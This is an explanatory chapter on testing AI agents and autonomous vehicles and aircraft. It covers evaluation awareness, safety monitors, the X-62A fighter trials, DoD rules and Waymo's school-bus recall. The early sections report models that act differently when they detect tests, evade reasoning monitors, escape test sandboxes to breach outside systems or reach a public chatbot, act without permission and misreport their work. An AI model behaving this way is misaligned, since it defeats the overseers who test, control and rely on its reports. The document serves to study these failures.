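Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make test results invalid because the model may behave differently in real use. If an agent asks for confirmation only when it detects a test, testers who see it ask in the mock shop will wrongly expect it to ask in real use.

A test can also raise a false alarm if the agent breaks rules only because it recognises the simulation. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, the model's reasoning described an action as out of bounds but harmless. The institute cautioned that awareness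 of the simulation could have influenced some of the behaviour. It still counted the actions as failures to follow instructions, which is reasonable because an agent that breaks rules whenever it believes it is in a simulation will sometimes mistake a real system for one.

Training can make a model more likely to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. A test environment that works early in training may therefore become less reliable even if nobody changes it.

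Williams and colleagues later compared real conversations, replayed conversations and purpose-built tests, using GPT-5.2. The table includes tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions, and for reward hacking, in which it exploits flaws in the scoring.

| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
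| GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the run as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its behaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The model reasons about how people oversee or score it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The first row shows only that the model can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't mean it considers the question unprompted. The model relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, and test designers can remove many of these. The other two rows depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, so they miss any awareness it doesn't write down.

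Newer models make that limit more serious. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings, the 2025 figures and the GPT-5.2 results come from different models and measures, so they can't be combined into a single trend. But if a model rarely writes that it is being tested, that is now weaker evidence that it has mistaken the test for real use.

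A team can at least check its own environment by mixing records from the mock shop with records from real customers and asking a model to sort the mock from the real. If the model identifies nearly all the mock records, the team should find out which details distinguish them before relying on test results from the mock shop.

### Agents that left their test environments

A simulated car's actions affect only the simulation, but an agent issues ordinary computer commands, which can affect real organisations if the test environment has a connection to the outside. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that this had happened.

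In the largest known case, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got out of the test environment, compromised outside accounts and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Eastern Eye reports that more than 1,000 agents were involved. OpenAI also disclosed that its systems had inappropriate contact with US and Australian government websites. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic had traced its models' breaches to misconfigured evaluations.

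In another case, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a restriction meant to keep it offline and used a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An agent that sends one request every ten seconds could send another 900 in that time. An alarm should therefore either stop the run automatically or alert a person on duty who has the authority to stop it.

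OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had since resumed training with the models' internet access cut off. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that the company also improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

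Isolating the agent from outside systems protects the test results as well as outsiders. If an agent consults a public chatbot, its score partly reflects the chatbot's abilities. If it changes a real website, the next run starts from different conditions. A team should therefore discard any run in which the agent reached an outside system, even if the agent completed the task, and investigate the run as a safety incident.

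Isolation can also make a test less realistic. An agent that finds every website unreachable may recognise that it is being tested, and Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. Their read-only connections make simulated tools more convincing, but even a read-only request sends data to an outside system. For agents with strong hacking skills, stored copies of the websites are safer, and some loss of realism is acceptable.

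### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release after internal tests. The model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

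The same model was less likely to give up on difficult work. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits, and a completion score alone would reward persistence. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tests this conflict directly by having a rule in the work environment block what the user wants. In one version, the program that runs the agent also pushes it to keep going.

In this case, testing before release stopped a product that had improved in other ways. But the press reports don't give the model's failure rates or the limits it missed, and OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself.

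On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most measures of whether it behaves as intended, according to passages thezvi quotes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, and Infobae reports that OpenAI is still investigating why. Inaccurate reporting was also one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Without the same measure and limit for both models, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra was better or OpenAI had accepted a lower standard.

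## Hardware, live trials and the decision to field

A shop can put a tested language-model agent into service by replacing the program that answers its customers. Software for a car or an aircraft takes more steps to field because it has to run on the vehicle's own computer, read real sensors and operate real brakes or control surfaces. Teams usually add these parts one or two at a time so that when a fault appears, they can check the newest parts first.

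### What each live step adds

The team first moves the software to the computer that will run it in service and keeps simulating everything else. The Department of Defense calls this a processor-in-the-loop test and uses it to check that decisions arrive in time. Suppose the pedestrian detector takes 80 milliseconds per image on the car's computer, and the camera delivers an image every 100 milliseconds. On a hot day the processor slows by 30% to avoid overheating, so each image takes 114 milliseconds and the system has to drop frames. Memory faults can take longer to appear. A program that fails to release 2 megabytes every minute will use up 2 gigabytes in almost 17 hours, so a ten-minute scenario won't reveal the leak. The team should therefore run the computer hot, and for longer than any expected trip.

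Live trials add the real car's brakes, tyres and weight to the test. Testers start slowly because a car at 20 km/h has only 8% of the kinetic energy it has at 70 km/h, so a failure does less damage. They raise the speed only after the car has behaved as the simulator predicted.

Testing with real sensors adds glare, dirt, vibration and small mounting errors. If a camera twists by one degree, a pedestrian 50 metres ahead appears almost 90 centimetres to one side, so someone on the pavement could appear to be in the car's path. On a closed track, the team can still control what the sensors detect, for example by pulling a dummy across the road on a cable.

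Real users may misunderstand the system or rely on it too much. The Department of Defense tells testers to check what happens when a system needs a person to step in and nobody does. It also warns that a human operator may add little protection, for example in missile defence, where operators may have too little time to respond or may trust the system blindly. Operational testers can look for such problems during wargames or training exercises.

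In what engineers often call a shadow test, a new version of existing software runs beside the old one and receives the same live inputs, but only the old version's outputs take effect. This exposes the new version to real conditions at their real frequency with little risk. However, the test is open-loop, meaning that the new version's outputs don't affect the inputs it receives next. If the software is a customer service agent, for example, customers reply to the old agent's messages, so the new agent never has to handle replies to its own.

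In a limited release, the new version serves a small share of real users. The release should last long enough to detect the failure rate the team is concerned about. Suppose a shop has 10,000 conversations a day and gives the new agent 1% of them. If the agent makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 conversations, the team has only a 50% chance of seeing one in the first week and needs 30 days for a 95% chance.

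The table gives possible start and stop rules. The first four rows are for the braking system and the last two are for a customer-service agent. A team would set its own limits.

| Step | Start when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Car's own computer | The version that will ship has passed the simulated scenarios | An answer takes more than 100 milliseconds, or differs from the desktop answer by more than the agreed limit |
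| Real car, simulated sensor data | The computer has run hot for a full day without a fault, and a safety driver can override it | The car stops more than one metre beyond the predicted point |
| Real sensors on a closed track | The stopping distances match the predictions at every speed | The car touches the dummy, or the safety driver has to brake |
| Real users | The car has passed at its top speed, and users know how to switch the system off | A user misreads a warning in a way that could cause a crash |
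| Trial beside the old system | The new version has no means of sending messages or changing records | Any of its outputs reaches a customer or a live database |
| Limited release | Staff have practised restoring the old version | The agent makes one serious error, or ordinary errors exceed the agreed rate |

After a stop, the team finds the cause before continuing. If the team changes the software, it goes back to the earliest step the change could affect. For a retrained detector, that step is the simulator.

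### The X-62A, from simulated dogfights to real ones

The best-known case of a learned component moving from simulation to a full-size aircraft comes from Air Combat Evolution, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began in 2019. The programme used the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft.

In August 2020, AI agents from several developers fought each other in simulated F-16s. The winner then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), four developers loaded their agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A, in early December 2022 and made multiple flights over several days at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The opponents and the aircraft's weapons were simulated.

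DARPA skipped a planned phase of flights on smaller aircraft, which by its estimate saved a year or more. The team got data from a real fighter sooner, but the first flights had people on board. A safety pilot who could take control made that risk easier to accept.

The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said the team had met no major problems but had found some differences from the simulated results. DARPA did not say what those differences were. For example, an agent might turn too late because the simulated aircraft responded faster than the real one, or because a sensor reading arrived late, and each fault would need a different repair. Without such details, other teams can't use the case to judge their own flight simulators.

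DARPA also studied whether pilots trusted the AI to handle a dogfight while they managed the wider battle. At the University of Iowa, Air Force test pilots flew jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded their physical reactions, which researchers used as clues to that trust.

In 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart. A pilot can hardly notice a mistake, decide and react in that time, so a safety switch alone would be weak protection, and distance limits have to be in place before the manoeuvre starts.

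The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of almost 4,800 lines per flight. Kohler does not describe how the team retested the changes between flights. The number of lines changed is a poor measure of the risk, because one wrong sign in a steering formula can matter more than changes to thousands of lines that only record data.

Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI independently, and they never had to do so during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but 21 flights is a small sample. Even if every flight had been a dogfight with the same software, the result would be consistent with pilots needing to disconnect the AI on up to 13% of flights. The software also kept changing, so each version flew fewer than 21 times.

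Kohler also leaves out how many dogfights took place, who won them and how often an agent broke a flight rule. The tests therefore support the claim that, under close supervision, the team could fly learned agents in a fighter without an accident, but they do not show that the agents fight better than people.

On 2 May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the front seat while the agents responded to a simulated threat. Neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the flight, according to Hatch and Kozaitis in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*.

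### Combat aircraft in late 2026

The X-62A is still a test aircraft. In April 2026, an AI agent used a real infrared sensor to track and intercept a live T-38 jet. Earlier tests had relied on simulated target data, so this one added the errors and delays of a real sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The company, which supplied the sensor pod and helped build the agents, does not say how many attempts failed. Even if none did, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 10.5%.

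A parallel test that month put another developer's agent on the aircraft and tried stricter safety rules that keep it within limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The next upgrade will add a radar, more sensors, more computing power and a modern data link.

The Air Force has modified other F-16s so that AI agents can fly them, in a project called VENOM. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reported in July that piloted flights and tests of the autonomous functions had recently begun.

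Collaborative Combat Aircraft are the Air Force's newer uncrewed jets, meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In August, the service was close to a possible decision on which companies would continue in the programme's second round, according to Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts*. Such a decision narrows the competition but does not clear an aircraft for combat. Because they carry no safety pilot, these jets also depend more on automatic limits.

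### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance can enforce such limits through a separate, simpler monitor, which checks what the AI component is about to do and takes over if the action would break a limit. The Department of Defense describes the monitor as a deterministic "wrapper", meaning the same inputs always produce the same response.

Take a car whose steering and speed come from a neural network. The team first sets a limit, for example that the car must never come within one metre of an obstacle. The network then sends each command to the monitor, which controls access to the accelerator and brakes. The monitor reads the car's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle from its own sensor and calculates how much room the car needs to stop:

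d = v·t + v²/(2a) + m

Here v is the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes act, a the braking rate and m the safety margin. At 14 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared and a margin of one metre, the car needs 4.2 + 14 + 1 = 19.2 metres.

If the obstacle is further away than that, the monitor passes the network's command to the car. Otherwise it blocks the command and brakes fully. The monitor has to act while stopping is still possible, so it will sometimes interrupt a network that was about to brake or steer away in time. After the car stops, the monitor records what happened and keeps control until a set condition is met, such as a clear road for five seconds.

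Besides protecting users, a monitor makes live testing safer. Testers can try more aggressive manoeuvres because a backup can recover the vehicle, and they can test different AI components with the same monitor.

But a monitor can't react to anything its own sensor misses, and it may rely on a false assumption. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, the monitor in the example would still start braking only 19.2 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 9.5 metres per second. Engineers could set the monitor for a wet road at all times, but it would then start braking 33 metres from every obstacle, even on a dry road.

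A monitor that checks only distance also can't detect that a car is driving safely to the wrong address. On a combat aircraft, checking height and separation doesn't show whether the agent has chosen the right target. Some systems also lack an obvious safe state. A car can stop on most roads, though not on a railway crossing, while an aircraft has to keep flying.

The department also allows monitors to use machine learning to recognise unusual behaviour. Such a monitor is no longer simple and needs much the same testing as the component it checks. For example, SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images also rejected many correct detections.

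### Does a monitor reduce the evidence needed?

In its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense claims that the strength of evidence required for certification "is relaxed" when a validated monitor is in place. The team can then focus on showing that the AI component stays within defined levels of risk, because the monitor handles conditions outside them.

Adding a monitor can greatly reduce the number of tests a team needs. Suppose the team can accept no more than one dangerous failure in 10,000 encounters. Without a monitor, it needs almost 30,000 runs without a failure to support that limit at 95% confidence. With a monitor, an accident requires the AI component to give a dangerous command and the monitor to let it through. If each happens at most once in 100 opportunities, the combined rate is at most one in 10,000. The team can support both limits together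 at the same confidence with 736 tests, made up of 368 runs in which the AI component gives no dangerous command and 368 tests in which the monitor blocks a dangerous command.

The saving is real only if the team measures how often the monitor fails when the AI component has actually failed. Heavy rain, for example, might cause errors in both the network's camera and the monitor's distance sensor. If the monitor then misses half of the dangerous commands, the accident rate is 1% × 50% = 0.5%, which is 50 times the limit. The 736 tests would be easier to run with invented commands on a dry, sunny day, but they would then not reveal this problem.

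The department's claim is therefore reasonable for a hazard that the monitor can measure independently, such as flying too low. It does not justify weaker evidence for other hazards, such as choosing the wrong target. Validating a monitor also takes a lot of work. The department lists extra verification among a monitor's drawbacks and says that defining its safety limits is a significant challenge. Its passage on certification gives no figure for how much evidence a monitor can replace.

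A monitor also does not show that the AI component is useful. A car that stops safely every few minutes might never hit anyone, but drivers would switch the system off. The team still needs to measure how well the AI component does its job and how often the monitor interrupts it.

### The written case for fielding

By the end of the live trials, a team may have thousands of simulated runs, a few hundred real ones and a long list of faults. The Department of Defense recommends an assurance case, which is a written argument, based on this evidence, that the system is fit for its purpose.

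For the braking system, the main claim might be that the car can safely brake for pedestrians on two-lane roads in daylight at up to 70 km/h. The team divides this into smaller claims about the detector, the time the computer needs, the stopping distance and the driver's reactions. For each smaller claim, the team gives evidence and explains why it is sufficient. For simulated results, the team also needs to cite the accreditation that covers their use.

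The team must also list reasons a claim might be false, which specialists call defeaters. For example, if every dummy on the track wore a light coat, the tests may not support the claim about the detector when pedestrians wear dark clothes. The team can run more tests, narrow the claim or leave the doubt in the document for the decision-maker to see, but it should not delete the doubt because there is no time to resolve it.

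Known limits should become operating rules wherever possible. If the tests support using the system in daylight but include only 30 runs at dusk, the car can switch the system off at dusk and tell the driver. A warning on page 80 of a manual is much weaker, since few drivers will read it.

The document should state the remaining risk in terms the decision-maker can weigh, such as the highest accident rate consistent with the evidence and the number of people exposed. The department acknowledges that combining confidence across a whole assurance case is difficult. The claims rest on different kinds of evidence, and some depend on judgement, so a single overall score would look more precise than it is.

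In US defence, an official with technical authority reviews the evidence and decides on certification. The official in charge of the acquisition then decides whether the programme moves to its next phase. The integrated test team advises but does not accept the risk. Separating these jobs makes sense in a company too, because a project leader who has promised a release date has a reason to consider the remaining risk small.

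Waiting can also be dangerous. The Department of Defense gives the example of a system that commanders want for an upcoming operation. Testers have not covered some of the expected conditions, and the system has already behaved in unintended ways several times, but using it at once might save lives. The department doesn't say whether to field it. A fair decision would compare the system with what troops would otherwise use. It might restrict the system to the conditions that testers have covered and set a date to reconsider. That restriction may not help if nobody can explain the unintended behaviour, because the team doesn't know which conditions cause it.

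### What DoD Directive 3000.09 requires

DoD Directive 3000.09 covers US weapons with autonomous functions. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense summarises the directive and quotes the rules on testing. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

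Senior officials must approve a system twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for the first and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. A working group checks that the application is complete.

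Before fielding, the system must go through verification, validation and realistic developmental and operational tests. Testers have to look for unexpected behaviour and check that the system resists cyberattack, that the AI component performs robustly, and that developers can quickly reprogram the system with new data.

After the first operational test, the military must keep collecting data and retest any change to make sure it has not weakened a critical safety feature. The directive calls for automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. Testers must look for new operating states, meaning modes such as searching, tracking or attacking, and any new or altered state requires its own tests. If a change affects which state can follow which, for example by letting a drone go from searching to attacking without tracking first, the whole system may need another operational test. The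 service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests, even if the software stays the same.

The directive sets no numerical pass limits. The department argues that technology would soon make such limits outdated and that developers might aim to meet them instead of building a good system. It also points out that the directive dates from 2012 and needed only small changes in 2023, but that record doesn't show that the reviews are strict enough. Without numerical limits, much depends on the reviewers and on the Pentagon's test office, which directs several of the retests and lost much of its staff in 2025.

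### Retesting after retraining or an update

For ordinary software, developers can limit retesting by separating critical code from the rest. If the flight controls run separately from the program that draws maps, a change to the map program needs only a short test. The Department of Defense recommends this separation, but it helps less with a neural network. Retraining can change every number in the network, so a team that improves how the network handles pedestrians in rain can't assume that it still handles pedestrians in sunshine as well as before.

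A retest therefore needs three groups of scenarios. One is a fixed regression set, which contains scenarios that earlier versions passed and every past failure the developers have fixed. The team should compare the versions scenario by scenario. Suppose the old detector passes 980 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one passes 985. The new version may have fixed 15 failures and introduced ten others. If those ten all involve children, the team should not field the update.

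The team adds scenarios based on field data, such as records of accidents, near misses, complaints and cases where a driver or monitor took over. One incident should lead to many scenarios with different speeds, distances and lighting. If developers fix the system only for the incident as recorded, it may fail again when, for example, a pedestrian walks slightly faster.

The third group is the independent test set, which the testers keep from the developers. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 suggests making this set more comprehensive over time and says that the requirements and test plans should define how it will grow. Whenever testers show the developers a failed scenario from this set, they should move it to the regression set and replace it with a new one, so that the independent set doesn't gradually become training material.

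### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had to change how its cars behave near school buses. US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, and wait until the children have crossed. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a media report of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. The agency recorded the case in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

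The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 such incidents. In one, a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. On 3 December, the regulator, NHTSA, formally asked Waymo for details in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

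Waymo filed a recall a week later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on before it had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo's recall documents, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, attribute this to a design meant to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The software could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus and needing to move out of the way.

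Both rules make sense on their own, but the fault appeared when they conflicted. A simulated test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have recorded a pass. The scenario has to continue until the bus retracts its stop arm, and the car has to stay stopped until then for the test to count as a pass.

A collision monitor would not necessarily have stopped the cars from passing the buses. Waymo said that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working during the passes, and that it knew of no injuries. A car can therefore keep the required distance and still break the law. A monitor could enforce a separate rule against moving while a stop arm is out, but it would need to recognise the arm reliably.

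*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until just before the 5 November release. This suggests the August release introduced the fault. If so, a regression test with a stopped school bus might have caught it. But schools had been closed for the summer, so an older fault could also have gone unnoticed.

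A limited release would probably have missed it. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, which makes roughly 30 million miles from late August to early December. Austin reported 19 violations and Atlanta six. If all 25 fell in that period, Waymo had one reported violation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a release to 5% of the fleet, driving 100,000 miles a week, would have only an 8% chance of producing a reported violation in its first week. Scripted scenarios are a much more efficient way to test rare encounters like these.

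Waymo owns its cars, so it could update all of them without waiting for customers. It finished the update on 17 November, before filing the recall. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the cars now performed better than human drivers around stopped buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). That was a strong claim to make less than a month after the update. To support a violation rate below 1%, Waymo would have needed about 300 independent encounters with stopped buses without a violation.

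More violations soon suggested that the repair was incomplete. The Austin district reported five in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the November violations may have happened before the update was complete, but the December one came after it. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining another incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 along with similar ones, and has not yet determined the cause. It puts the recall at 3,067 vehicles.

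In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the fault. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's finding that "a majority of incidents" happened after the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

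Both statements can be true, because the November 2025 update may have failed in some situations that later changes corrected. Waymo had received 12 citations in less than two months in 2025. At that rate, it would have received about 30 in five months of school, so receiving none since March is unlikely to be luck. But citations count only the violations that someone records and pursues, and the number also falls if the cars meet fewer buses. To judge the repair, NHTSA needs the number of violations and the number of encounters with stopped buses for each software version, including encounters that nobody reported.
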